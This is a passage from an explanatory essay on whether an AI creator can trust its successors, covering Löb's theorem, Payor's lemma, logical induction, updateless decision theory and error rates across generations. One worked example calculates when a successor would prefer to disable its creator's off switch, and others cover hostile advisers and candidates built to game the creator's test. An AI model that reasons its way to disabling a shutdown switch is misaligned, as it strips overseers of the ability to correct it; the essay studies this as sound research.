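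X even accepts some successors that reason in a stronger theory. One such successor accepts every program that PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) proves to be a winner. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so X would accept a program that refuses chocolate and would lose in two steps. So if X cannot lose in two steps, the successor's extra axiom is true. In that case, each program V that the successor accepts behaves exactly like a program that X accepts, namely V with an added instruction to say yes and accept nobody if PA is inconsistent. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so X accepts the successor. X avoids the countdown of theories, in which each successor had to be weaker than its creator, because it proves only that the successor is no closer to losing than X is, never that the successor wins.

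Wei Dai's program X uses the subset rule, accepting Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. If PA is sound, every later successor also meets X's standard, so X wins. Slepnev found a program that the no-sooner rule accepts and the subset rule rejects, but withheld it as a puzzle for readers.

One solution is to let Z accept nobody and say yes to chocolate only if PA is consistent, which it finds out from the oracle. Let Y say yes to chocolate, and accept Z if PA is consistent and nobody otherwise. PA proves that Y is a winner, because whenever Y accepts Z, Z says yes. The no-sooner rule therefore accepts Y. The subset rule rejects Y, because it requires a proof in PA that Wei Dai's program accepts everything Y accepts, and Wei Dai's program rejects Z. It rejects Z because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot prove that Z says yes.

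The no-sooner rule accepts everything that the subset rule accepts. Suppose PA can prove this. Then any program that provably accepts only what the subset rule accepts also provably accepts only what the no-sooner rule accepts. Such a program cannot lose sooner, so the no-sooner rule accepts it. This shows that the claim is true if it is provable, so it follows by Löb's theorem.

The difference matters for successors that are supposed to improve. Under the subset rule, no later generation can be more permissive than the creator, so a successor that had learned to recognise a safe design its creator could not would fail the test.

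### A proof for each successor as it arrives

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returns to the chocolate model and changes what the creator has to prove. Under the proven-winner rule, a single proof made today must guarantee all later proofs, of any length. Payor requires only a proof that each later successor will come with its own proof.

A program is *good* if it says yes to chocolate and, for every successor the program accepts, PA proves that the successor is good. The definition refers to itself only inside the phrase "PA proves", where Gödel's technique makes this legitimate. Payor's program accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good.

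For this program to accept itself, PA must prove that every successor the program accepts is provably good. This proof is immediate because the program accepts only provably good successors. Someone who believes that PA is sound can follow any chain of successors, accept what is proved at each step as true, and conclude that the program is a winner, but the program cannot draw this conclusion about itself.

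Payor credits a contributor called Giles with stating the idea thirteen years earlier. It is also Wei Dai's rule in another form. Payor's program accepts exactly the programs that PA proves good, so "good" means "says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Payor's program accepts", which is the subset rule.

A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* worried that a self-referential definition of "good" might have many solutions. A program would then trust its exact copies but not variants built on another solution, which would make it little better than CliqueBot. The commenter withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

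Payor also argues that the new program accepts every successor that the proven-winner rule accepts. This holds for successors that accept another program only because they have found something, such as a proof, since PA can retrace what they found. The claim fails for program Y in the puzzle, which acts on the *absence* of a proof, because PA proves that Y is a winner but Payor's program rejects it.

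Payor gives a different example of a successor that the new program wrongly rejects. This successor accepts V if PA proves that a proof of V's goodness exists. To approve it, the program would need to prove that whenever PA proves such a proof exists, one does exist. This is the old problem of a theory having to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

Slepnev's no-sooner rule can accept this successor. Suppose PA proved that a certain proof exists when it doesn't, and let U be a program that accepts no programs and says yes to chocolate only if that proof exists. PA would prove that U is a winner, so X would accept U, U would refuse chocolate, and X would lose in two steps. So if X cannot lose in two steps, any proof that PA proves to exist does exist, and a successor that acts on such results is no closer to losing than X.

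Payor calls the fix brittle because it depends on the successor searching for proofs in the same way as its creator. The chocolate model's goal is also convenient, since it only requires that no program ever refuse. The procrastination paradox would return if the goal were instead an outcome that some program must eventually bring about.

The model supports Slepnev's argument by showing that an idea from game theory can be adapted to help with succession. But it leaves out a large part of the game, because Y never evaluates X, and Y's answer about chocolate doesn't depend on whether X trusts it. The model is self-referential because a program may have to judge its own copy, whereas with two FairBots, each one's decision depends on finding a proof about the other's decision.

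### A handover is not a Prisoner's Dilemma

A creator that is certain its successor is faithful does best by handing over to it, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains by defecting even when certain that the other player will cooperate.

This changes which program has to read the other. Duclaux and colleagues give each player a separate *transparency map*, which determines what that player's program learns about the other program. The map can reveal the whole program or only a hint about it, such as its model family. If the map reveals nothing, the player is in effect choosing a move.

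Cooperation by reading code requires both programs to be readable. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma player 1 can read player 2's program, but player 2 cannot read player 1's. Player 2's move is then the same whatever player 1 submits, so player 1 has no reason to submit FairBot and does best with a program that defects. Player 2 expects this and defects as well.

One-way reading is enough for a handover, because a creator that reads its successor's code and finds a faithful agent has no reason not to hand over. Similarly, in the example from Kovařík and colleagues, one-way simulation helps Alice because she gains by trusting a system that deserves it.

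A creator may also be able to choose what its successor wants. If the second player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cared only about the first player's payoff, it would cooperate whatever the first player did, because its cooperation adds 3 to that payoff. The creator would still need to know that the successor has this goal and pursues it competently, but would not need to give it an incentive to cooperate.

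One commenter asked whether Slepnev meant that an agent cooperates because doing so best serves its own goals or because it cares about the other agent. Slepnev mostly meant the first, and asked why anyone would build an AI that cares about the well-being of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. A creator, however, would want its successor to care about the creator's goal.

Another commenter argued that an agent always knows the goal of an agent it creates, but has no reason to believe a stranger, who can send fake source code. Somebody replied that human parents have at best a hazy understanding of their children's goals. Another reply claimed that Löb's theorem implies an agent can be certain only about agents less powerful than itself. That overstates the theorem, which does not prevent a creator from reading a goal written in the successor's code. If the goal has to be inferred,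 the comparison with parents fits better.

The creator also has better access. One commenter pointed out that nobody can fake the source code in self-modification, because the creator can build the successor inside a virtual machine and inspect all of it. The commenter added that *logical uncertainty* remains, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. The creator may have all of the successor's code without knowing what that code will do.

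The commenter who had raised the possibility of fake source code also predicted that any two sufficiently advanced agents that were strangers to each other would go to war. Slepnev disagreed, arguing that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would work out how a war would probably end and divide the resources accordingly. They could design a joint AI, build it where both can watch, gradually move their resources to it and then shut themselves down.

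Others objected that if this plan requires both agents to shut down at the same moment, each can cheat by staying on. One commenter cited the political scientist James Fearon's conclusion that rational states go to war for two main reasons, private information and the inability to commit to a bargain. Slepnev thought sufficiently rational agents should be able to commit, and suggested that one side could promise a larger share if the other proved a hidden advantage. The commenters answered that merely mentioning such an advantage might weaken it. Slepnev granted that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that a decade had brought almost no progress.

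### Candidates that somebody wrote in order to be accepted

CliqueBot's threat to defect works because the other player wants its cooperation and can submit a matching program to get it. A creator's refusal has no such effect on a candidate that nobody wrote to meet the creator's standard. A candidate produced by a search or an accident has nothing to gain from being trusted, so a stricter standard only affects which candidates the creator accepts and does not make any of them more faithful.

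*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes a program from the person behind it. In its example, Bob sends a robot to offer Alice an investment, and Alice can simulate the robot but not Bob. Since Bob wants Alice to trust him, he may make the robot easier to understand or even pay part of the cost of simulating it. A creator that writes its own successor has no one like Bob to deal with, but one that chooses among programs supplied by others does. Those suppliers want their programs accepted, and an honest, readable design is only one way to achieve that.

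In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove what a candidate can do if its behavior depends on the creator's test. Their test always finishes and either approves or rejects a proposed update. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The candidate runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if approved and 1 if rejected.

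This candidate is an improvement exactly when the test rejects it, so the test is wrong whether it approves or rejects. No test of this kind can therefore approve every improvement and nothing else. Adding random choices does not help, even if the test is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, and neither does hiding the test from whoever writes the candidates. Looking for just one improvement among many proposals does not help either, even with access to the code that generates them.

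Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee for a restricted version of the problem. A creator that scores programs only on what they do within a fixed time, and considers a known, finite number of proposals, can run them all and find one that improves this time-limited score, if one exists. But they construct a series of updates in which the time-limited score rises in every round while the true score falls.

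The winning programs in the chocolate model reject some winners as a trade-off for safety. If PA is consistent, Z from the puzzle is a winner, and they all reject it. A creator can often tolerate such mistakes. In the worked decision, refusing a faithful successor loses 2, the difference between 3 and 1, whereas accepting an unfaithful one loses 11.

A candidate that reads its creator's test behaves much more like an opponent in a program game than like a tool. So Slepnev's comparison fits best when the creator did not write the candidate. Slepnev describes that case, in which someone proposes a self-modification to the agent.

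### What the successor needs to know about its creator

FairBot's trust is mutual because each program proves something about the other. In a handover, the successor's view of its creator matters only if the creator can still affect the successor's work.

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not want to modify the other, given the opportunity. They apply this definition to an AI system's trust in its later versions, to trust between agents in general, and to trust between people and AI systems in both directions. They connect an AI system's trust in people with *corrigibility*, the property of not wanting to interfere when someone sets out to modify the system or shut it down.

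If the creator was an earlier version of the same agent, it no longer runs, so there is nothing left to modify, and the successor only needs to trust the records it inherited. If the creator keeps a switch that can stop the successor, the successor needs to know whether the creator uses it well.

Suppose the successor shares the creator's goal and is 90 percent sure that its plan is good. A good plan is worth 3, a bad one −10, and a plan that the creator stops is worth 0. The creator stops 80 percent of bad plans, but also stops 10 percent of good ones by mistake. If the successor disables the switch, it can expect

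0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7.

If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

0.9 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.23.

The successor should therefore leave the switch alone. At 99 percent confidence, the figures are 2.87 with the switch disabled and about 2.65 with it in place, so the successor would prefer to disable it. Its preference changes at about 96 percent confidence. A successor can have the right goal and still not trust its creator because it is more confident than its creator's error rate warrants. If the creator stopped good and bad plans equally often, the switch would only lower the expected payoff of any plan worth carrying out.

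To trust its creator, the successor has to establish that the creator's interventions serve their shared goal well enough to outweigh the harm from mistaken ones. If the creator is a program, this may be easier than establishing that the successor can be trusted. A more capable agent can often predict a less capable one, so the Vingean principle is not an obstacle, and a successor with a stronger theory can prove that its creator's theory is sound. A human creator has no source code to read, so the successor would have to judge from behaviour.

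The successor may also have worse evidence than the creator has. A creator that builds its successor in a virtual machine can be sure it has the successor's real code, but it can show the successor a fake world and fake code for the creator. If the successor knows this, it may have little reason to believe anything it has learned about the creator.

Suppose the successor has a goal of its own, and the creator has promised it something for its work, such as a share of the resources. If the creator would gain by breaking the promise once the work is done, the successor must verify that the creator will keep its word, and the creator must still verify the successor. Each program now has to read the other, and the situation has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

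### Which of the premises survive

Slepnev's first claim is true but incomplete. An agent that creates a successor and an agent that cooperates with a stranger both need another agent's actions to serve their goals. But an agent usually has to give a stranger a reason to cooperate, which a creator can avoid if it can choose its successor's goal.

The second claim holds almost entirely. Even with complete access to the code, a creator remains uncertain about what a capable successor will do, just as a player remains uncertain about a complicated opponent. The exceptions are successors simple enough to analyse, and a creator can build only those if it is willing to give up the abilities of the others.

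Accepting a successor and cooperating with another program need different procedures. PrudentBot does better than FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it defects against CooperateBot. A creator that judged successors by the same rule would reject one that served it unconditionally, which is about the best successor it could hope for. Still, self-reference, Löb's theorem and proofs about source code are useful in both problems, and the no-sooner rule shows that a cooperation result can suggest a way to accept successors.

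Slepnev also has not shown that the problems are about equally hard. Even if every good theory of cooperation were also a theory of self-modification, that would show only that self-modification is no harder than cooperation. It could still be easier. To rule that out, one would have to turn a method for trusting successors into a method for cooperating with strangers.

The proposal for a joint AI comes close to doing this. Two agents that cannot trust each other might trust a third agent they build together in full view. But first they have to agree on what it should want, disclose what they know and make sure that neither cheats during the transfer. A lone creator has none of these problems, but it has to vouch for everything its successor and all later successors may do, whereas a FairBot has to prove only one move.

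## Trust in degrees: expected utility instead of proof

A creator that weighs probabilities can hand over its work without proving that every action its successor takes will achieve the goal. It needs only a good enough chance that the handover goes well, which was about 85 percent in the worked decision. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop such a creator. But Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove that any such agent would trust its successor.

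### Löb's theorem without certainty

Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner assigns to φ, and suppose the reasoner can form beliefs about P. A natural counterpart of "φ is provable" is "P(φ) is at least 99 percent". Löb's theorem would then mean that a reasoner able to prove "if P(φ) is at least 99 percent, then φ" can also prove φ.

Armstrong's counterexample takes a contradiction, ⊥, as φ. The reasoner can prove that it gives the negation of ⊥ a probability of at least 99 percent. If it also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P(⊥) is at most 1 percent. It can therefore prove the conditional "if P(⊥) is at least 99 percent, then ⊥", because the condition is false. But it cannot prove ⊥ unless it is inconsistent, so the theorem fails. PA has no equivalent argument, because it would first have to prove that ⊥ is unprovable, which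 would mean proving its own consistency.

The usual proof of the theorem fails at the rule □A → □□A, because a probabilistic reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately. If P(φ) is at least 99 percent, the reasoner can be almost certain that P(φ) is at least 98.999 percent, but not that it is at least 99 percent. This margin can be arbitrarily small, but not zero.

The slack is necessary to handle sentences such as "the probability of this sentence is below 30 percent." A reasoner that knew its own probabilities exactly would know whether the sentence was true. It would then have to assign it probability 1 if it was true, which would make it false, or 0 if it was false, which would make it true. With some slack, the reasoner can settle on 30 percent and remain unsure whether the exact figure is below 30. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proved in 2013 that there is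 a coherent way to assign probabilities with this kind of approximate self-knowledge.

Their proof gives no way to compute the probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post that invited comments on the result, warns that the result does not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. Someone would still have to find a computable version and work out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

Even a computable version would only permit a creator to trust its successor's probabilities, not require it to. The creator could consistently believe that statements to which its successor gives 99 percent are true 99 percent of the time, or that they are true half the time. Similarly, someone who expects to be drunk tonight can have coherent beliefs and still not trust the opinion they will have then about whether to drive home.

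Expected utility theory gives a creator reason to trust its successor in one simple case. Suppose the creator must choose between two routes, one worth 10 and the other worth 0, and has no idea which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 5. The successor will have a traffic report that is right 80 percent of the time, so leaving the choice to it has an expected value of 8, even though the creator can't predict which route it will take. If the successor shares the creator's goal and initial beliefs, and gathering evidence doesn't itself reduce utility, more evidence never lowers the expected value of the best choice.

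That argument assumes the successor draws every correct conclusion from its evidence. A more capable successor may have the same evidence as its creator and know more only because it has thought longer. To trust it for that reason, the creator needs an account of how beliefs should change through thinking alone.

### Reflective oracles

An agent can't weigh what a similar agent will do unless it can represent that agent's reasoning, which may include reasoning about the first agent. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein dealt with this regress by giving their agents an imaginary device called a reflective oracle.

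The oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M always outputs 0 or 1 and may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers keep the oracle consistent. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers works for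 all programs at once.

Agents with a reflective oracle can calculate the expected utility of each move against opponents doing the same calculation, and they end up in a Nash equilibrium. So with such an oracle, agents that maximise expected utility can hold consistent beliefs about each other and themselves.

However, no real machine could answer the oracle's questions, since they cover computations of any length. The oracle also makes trust too easy. A creator could ask it what its successor would do, so a tiling result for such agents would not explain how to trust a successor that one cannot predict. Demski considers this the main reason to look for another approach.

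### Logical induction

A reasoner with limited computing power must estimate the probability of statements it has not had time to prove or refute. For example, nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so 1 in 10 is a sensible probability that it is a 7, even though the digit is fully determined. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor developed a theory of such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016).

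Their reasoner runs a market in sentences. On day n it sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a share that pays 1 if the sentence φ is true. This price is its probability for φ. A slower process lists more and more theorems. The traders are all the betting strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

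The stricter, traditional argument for the laws of probability holds that a rational agent must never accept a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this tacitly assumes the agent and the bookmaker have the same knowledge. A bookmaker who has worked out more mathematics can always find bets the agent will lose, so logical induction protects the agent only against bets that are easy enough to find.

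An inductor learns to recognise theorems before it has proofs of them, because the traders would profit from any pattern its prices didn't reflect. If a fast program lists only provable sentences, their prices approach 1 as the list goes on, however long the proofs are.

The inductor also comes to trust its own later prices. For each day n, choose a later day f(n), a sentence φₙ, a probability pₙ and a small positive margin δₙ. A program must be able to compute φₙ, pₙ and δₙ in time polynomial in n, and f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Let Hₙ measure whether the later price of φₙ is higher than pₙ:

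- Hₙ is 0 if the price on day f(n) is at most pₙ.
- Hₙ is 1 if that price is at least pₙ + δₙ.
- Between these two prices, Hₙ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for an expected value calculated from the prices on day n. The self-trust theorem states that

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Hₙ] ≥ pₙ × Eₙ[Hₙ] − εₙ,

where εₙ tends to 0 as n grows. Put loosely, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 90 percent confident of a statement, then on that supposition it is already at least about 90 percent confident. The gradual rise in Hₙ is there for the same reason as the slack in Armstrong's argument, because a sharp cut-off would let in sentences about their own price.

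The inequality holds because a trader could exploit prices that persistently violated it. If the left side were too low, the trader could buy a contract that pays 1(φₙ) × Hₙ and sell pₙ contracts that pay Hₙ. On day f(n), the trader can see the price of φₙ. If it is above pₙ, the trader can sell its claim on φₙ for more than it owes. If not, both kinds of contract are worthless. The trader would profit repeatedly, which an inductor's prices don't allow.

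The theorem has gaps as a reason for trusting a successor. It concerns the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. If the later high price is very unlikely, εₙ can be larger than every other term in the formula, and the creator then learns nothing from it. Most importantly, the theorem compares an inductor's beliefs with the later beliefs of the same inductor, but a successor may run a different program, and it takes actions as well as holding beliefs. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about actions. Under conditions on how fast the estimates converge, an agent based on an inductor eventually trusts its own sequence of actions over any other that is quick to compute, for a fixed number of steps.

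### An agent that gains nothing by modifying itself

Demski and colleagues prove their tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

They chose it because better-known theories fail to tile. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on what it sees refuses after heads, since paying then only loses money. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, whereas an updateless agent pays without being rewritten.

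In the formal setting, a policy assigns an action to every possible observation, which includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix in advance what the agent will do on another observation. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing in the agent. For example, a robot might only pretend to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. The agent calculates every expected utility from its original probabilities.

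UDT 1.1, one of two versions of UDT, chooses its whole policy at once, and its tiling theorem is almost immediate to prove. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that an agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it arrives at it. For any policy that includes self-modifications, some policy without them leads to the same behaviour and is therefore just as good. But an agent that has already chosen all its responses has no later decisions left to trust, and no real agent could choose them all in one calculation.

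UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent badly coordinated with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and each time remembers only whether this is the first or second press. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes it presses green the other time with probability q, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). When q is below one third, it presses red, although pressing green both times would earn more. An agent like this would have good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

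A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to rule such cases out. Demski and colleagues could do it by assuming outright that the actions of any better policy also look at least as good one at a time, and they prove a theorem on that basis, but they find it unsatisfying because the agent then trusts itself only by assumption. Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is an ordinary action that modifies nothing.
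- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modification is worth exactly as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to give the new response anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: suppose the agent learns only that its other response will be the one belonging to the best pair of actions. It then expects at least as much as it would from the best pair it could name.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the other response that looks best by itself is also the one belonging to the best pair.
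- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, though it need not know which action that is.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modification. Picture the other observation as a later moment. The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action in six steps:

1. By fine-grained fairness, the modification is worth the same as its harmless twin now together with the forced action later.
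2. The twin is an ordinary action, so this is no better than the best ordinary action now with the forced action later.
3. That is no better than the best pair of actions, with both the present and the later action free to vary.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it knows the later action only by the description "the one belonging to the best pair".
5. By action coordination, it can replace this description with "the one that looks best at the time".
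6. It already knows that it will take the action that looks best at the time, so the description adds no information. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

The theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally, because the agent never has to work out what it will do later. But the assumption of faith in joint argmax comes close to violating the principle. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

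Much of the trust also comes from the assumption itself. Suppose an agent expects 6 from fixing its later action as "turn left". It suspects a bug in the routine that will otherwise choose for it, and expects only 4 from whatever the routine recommends, so it prefers to fix the action now. The theorem does not apply to this agent, because the agent lacks faith in joint argmax, and the theorem does not explain how it could acquire that faith. If the faith is off by at most ε, the fourth step is also off by at most ε and the other steps are unaffected, so the agent never expects to gain more than ε by modifying itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 document on the website of a mathematics student who signs as Ed, makes this observation, and readers can check it from the six steps.

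The tightest restriction for a creator is the limit of one changed response, because handing over to a successor changes every response. Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax the limit but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, since it will never have seen all the consequences.

"Never strictly prefers" also allows ties, in which the agent may or may not modify itself. Every expected utility in the proof comes from the agent's own probabilities and utility function, so an agent with mistaken probabilities or a harmful goal can satisfy all five assumptions, and the theorem then applies to it too.

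### From ideal agents to limited ones

The theorem assumes probabilities that are sensible from the start, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An updateless agent built on an inductor would keep acting on those early probabilities.

A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests what the agent should do instead. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after every set of practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. An updateless agent uses new information exactly when that is the better policy, and Demski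 and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way.

Nobody has worked out how. It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its mind by thinking. One candidate is the full list of the agent's current probabilities, but a sentence that states the whole list is too long for the agent to have assigned it a probability yet. Eisenstat's unpublished modification of logical induction adds rules for these very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few other conditions would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

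Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes another idealisation. The first paper treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions, with known effects that never fail. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. For example, a robot crossing a wet floor may accidentally short-circuit itself.

The change makes trust an ordinary matter of weighing expected gains and losses. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the robot's later decisions go ahead as designed and 2 if a short circuit disrupts them. With a 5 percent risk of disruption, the action is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6, so the robot should give up as much as 0.4 to avoid the risk. If the robot distrusted its later decisions, it would value disrupting them more than letting them go ahead, and might look for wet floors to cause a short circuit.

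### Is proof the wrong standard?

Demski once worked on the Löbian approach to tiling but lost interest, because the probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious than the devices that get around Löb's theorem. Demski also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better than searching for proofs does. Trying to prove a safety condition for every action seems to Demski a worse plan than proving that the system as a whole has certain properties, that these persist under reasonable assumptions, and that nothing terrible happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong. Demski still expects Löbian reasoning to matter when agents coordinate, perhaps through Payor's lemma.

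The work on logic may have been useful even if no agent ever acts on proofs alone. In a reply published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that any general intelligence will face problems where it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. The researcher expects a theory of reasoning under that limitation to make such systems easier to understand. Logical induction, which came out of MIRI, is a theory of this kind.

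A proof also protects against the tendency to overestimate the candidate that looks best. If a creator compares 1,000 equally good candidate successors, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the candidate with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 better than it is. A creator that knows how large its errors are can correct for this, but one that doesn't may hand over to a successor worse than itself. A valid proof about a candidate remains valid however many others the creator compares.

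But a proof about a physical machine starts from a description of that machine. A creator that is 99 percent sure the description is accurate can be at most 99 percent sure of the proof's conclusion, unless it has other evidence. Demski therefore seems right that a creator's final judgement has to be probabilistic, though proofs can still be the best evidence for parts of it.

More recently Demski has set aside the search for an ideal decision theory for a model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, the model has two logical inductors, one for human scientific and philosophical progress and one for the progress of AI. The question is when the human inductor should trust the AI inductor. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer it, because the prices belong to two different reasoners.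 The human inductor could presumably learn from the AI inductor's track record, but that record would cover only questions that get settled.

An agent can trust an adviser partially. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an agent consulting an AI adviser that may be misaligned. The agent's best policy is to accept the adviser's probabilities if they fall within a certain range, the trust region, and otherwise to act as if they lay on its edge.

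For example, suppose a statement is true with probability one half, and the agent must name a probability for it, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The adviser knows the answer. It is honest with probability 80 percent, and otherwise it tries to make the agent's penalty as high as possible, which it does by always reporting the opposite of the truth. When the adviser reports that the statement is certainly true, the agent should name 80 percent. Its average penalty is then 0.16, compared with 0.25 if it ignored the adviser. If the adviser is honest with probability one half or less, a hostile adviser can mix its reports so that they carry no information, and the agent gains nothing by listening. Dworczak and Smolin derive thresholds of this kind for more general cases. A creator can limit its trust in this way only until it hands over the final decision to its successor.

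### Errors over many generations

In the chain described after the worked decision, each handover has an independent 99 percent chance of success and failures are never repaired. The chance that 100 handovers in a row succeed is therefore 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Raising that to 90 percent requires each handover to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. In an endless chain with any fixed, nonzero chance of failure at each handover, the chance that every handover succeeds is zero.

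An endless chain can do better if the chance of failure shrinks fast enough. If that chance starts at 1 percent and halves with every generation, the whole chain succeeds with a probability of about 98 percent. The imprecision in a probabilistic reasoner's knowledge of itself is therefore harmless, since each generation can make it as small as it likes. A creator can't do the same with the chance that it has misunderstood its successor's design.

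The 37 percent figure also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the only possible fault is a flaw in a proof checker that every generation uses, and the flaw exists with probability 1 percent. Then all 100 handovers succeed with probability at least 99 percent, because every handover succeeds if the checker is sound. In a mixed case, with a 0.9 percent chance of a shared flaw and a further 0.1 percent chance of failure at each handover, all 100 handovers succeed about 90 percent of the time. The first handover is equally reliable in all three cases.

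Uncertainty about the rate of failure has a similar effect. If a creator thinks it equally likely that its method never fails and that it fails 2 percent of the time, it should be 99 percent confident that the next handover will succeed, and about 57 percent confident that 100 handovers will all succeed. Most of that 57 percent comes from the possibility that the method never fails. Past successes are then evidence about later ones, though relying on them carries some risk. An older version of MATS's *Abram Demski* warns that observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalise, because such agents can break a reliable pattern, often on purpose.

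Shared errors make inspection less effective, however. Three independent reviewers who each miss a tenth of faults will together miss one in a thousand, while three copies of the same reviewer will miss one in ten. A creator whose successors are edited copies of itself should expect them to share its blind spots. Its chain of handovers may well be more reliable than a calculation assuming independent errors suggests, but its successors will be worse than independent reviewers at finding the faults they inherit.

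The arithmetic changes again if later generations can correct earlier mistakes. Suppose a faithful agent produces an unfaithful successor 1 percent of the time, and an unfaithful agent produces a faithful one 10 percent of the time. As the chain grows, the chance that a given generation is faithful approaches 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent. If unfaithful agents produce faithful successors only 1 percent of the time, the chance approaches 50 percent.

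Whether 10 percent is realistic depends on the mistake. A successor with the right goal and a false belief has reason to look for the error, and more thinking or evidence may reveal it. A successor with the wrong goal usually has reason to pass that goal on, so its chance of producing a faithful successor is probably close to zero unless somebody outside the chain can step in. More thinking can also make a flawed agent worse. The ability to self-modify doesn't harm a perfectly rational agent, but when an agent's rationality is limited, small misjudgements can compound through self-modification until its performance has fallen exponentially and its original goal is lost.

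Correction also cannot undo permanent damage. With the 10 percent repair rate, the hundredth successor has a 91 percent chance of being faithful, but there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one agent in the chain was unfaithful while it was in control.

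## What it means for a successor to have the same goal

A faithful successor must, among other things, have its creator's goal, so a creator estimating the chance of faithfulness has to know what having the same goal means. It could mean that the two agents run the same code, have behaved alike so far, have the same utility function (the rule that assigns a number to each outcome), or favour the same outcomes. Agents can match in one of these respects and differ in another.

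### Code, behaviour, utility and outcomes

Two delivery drones that run identical programs will fly to different places if they have different maps. Different code can also produce the same behaviour, which is why CliqueBot rejects many programs that act just as it does.

Agents that have behaved alike so far may still have different utility functions. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes an experiment in which an AI system learned to open locked chests. It needed a key for each chest and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the system still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent whose only goal was to open chests would have acted the same way in training but left the spare keys alone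 in the new environment.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret because, as Levine notes, the same actions fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A drone that sets a pizza down on a highway may be trying to deliver it using a wrong map, or trying to block traffic using a correct one.

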